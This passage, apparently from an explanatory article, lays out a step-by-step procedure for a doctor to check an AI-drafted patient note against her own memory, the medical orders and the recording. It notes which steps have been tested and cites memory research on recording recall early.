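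| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Straight after the visit, write a few lines from memory, before opening the draft. | Tested without AI. Early recall has mixed effects on later memory. |
| Read the draft specifically to find errors. | Tested on laypeople with an AI police report. It reduced the harm from misinformation. |
| Compare the draft with the list. | Not tested with AI drafts. |
| Check drugs, doses and tests against the orders, even if they look right. | Not tested with medical orders. Body-camera footage helped laypeople with an AI police report. |
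| If the list and the draft disagree, play that part of the recording or ask the patient. | Not tested as a way of resolving such conflicts. |
| If nothing settles the question, say so in the note. | Not tested. |
| Keep the list with the note, and consult both if someone asks later. | Not tested. |

Nobody has tested the whole procedure. The doctor should make the list before reading the draft, because a list written afterwards might simply repeat it. The doctor should also make the list on Monday. In an experiment by Bird and colleagues that involved no misinformation, students who described a film straight away got 22% or 23% of questions wrong one to two weeks later, depending on the kind of account they gave, compared with 32% for students who had not described it.

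The procedure could still miss some errors. If the draft changed a detail that was in neither the doctor's list nor the orders, such as which knee hurt, she would have to notice it from memory or play the recording. At half a minute per patient, the lists would take her ten minutes on a day with 20 visits, and the other checks would take longer. A clinic could reduce the work by requiring the full procedure only for notes that start or change a treatment.
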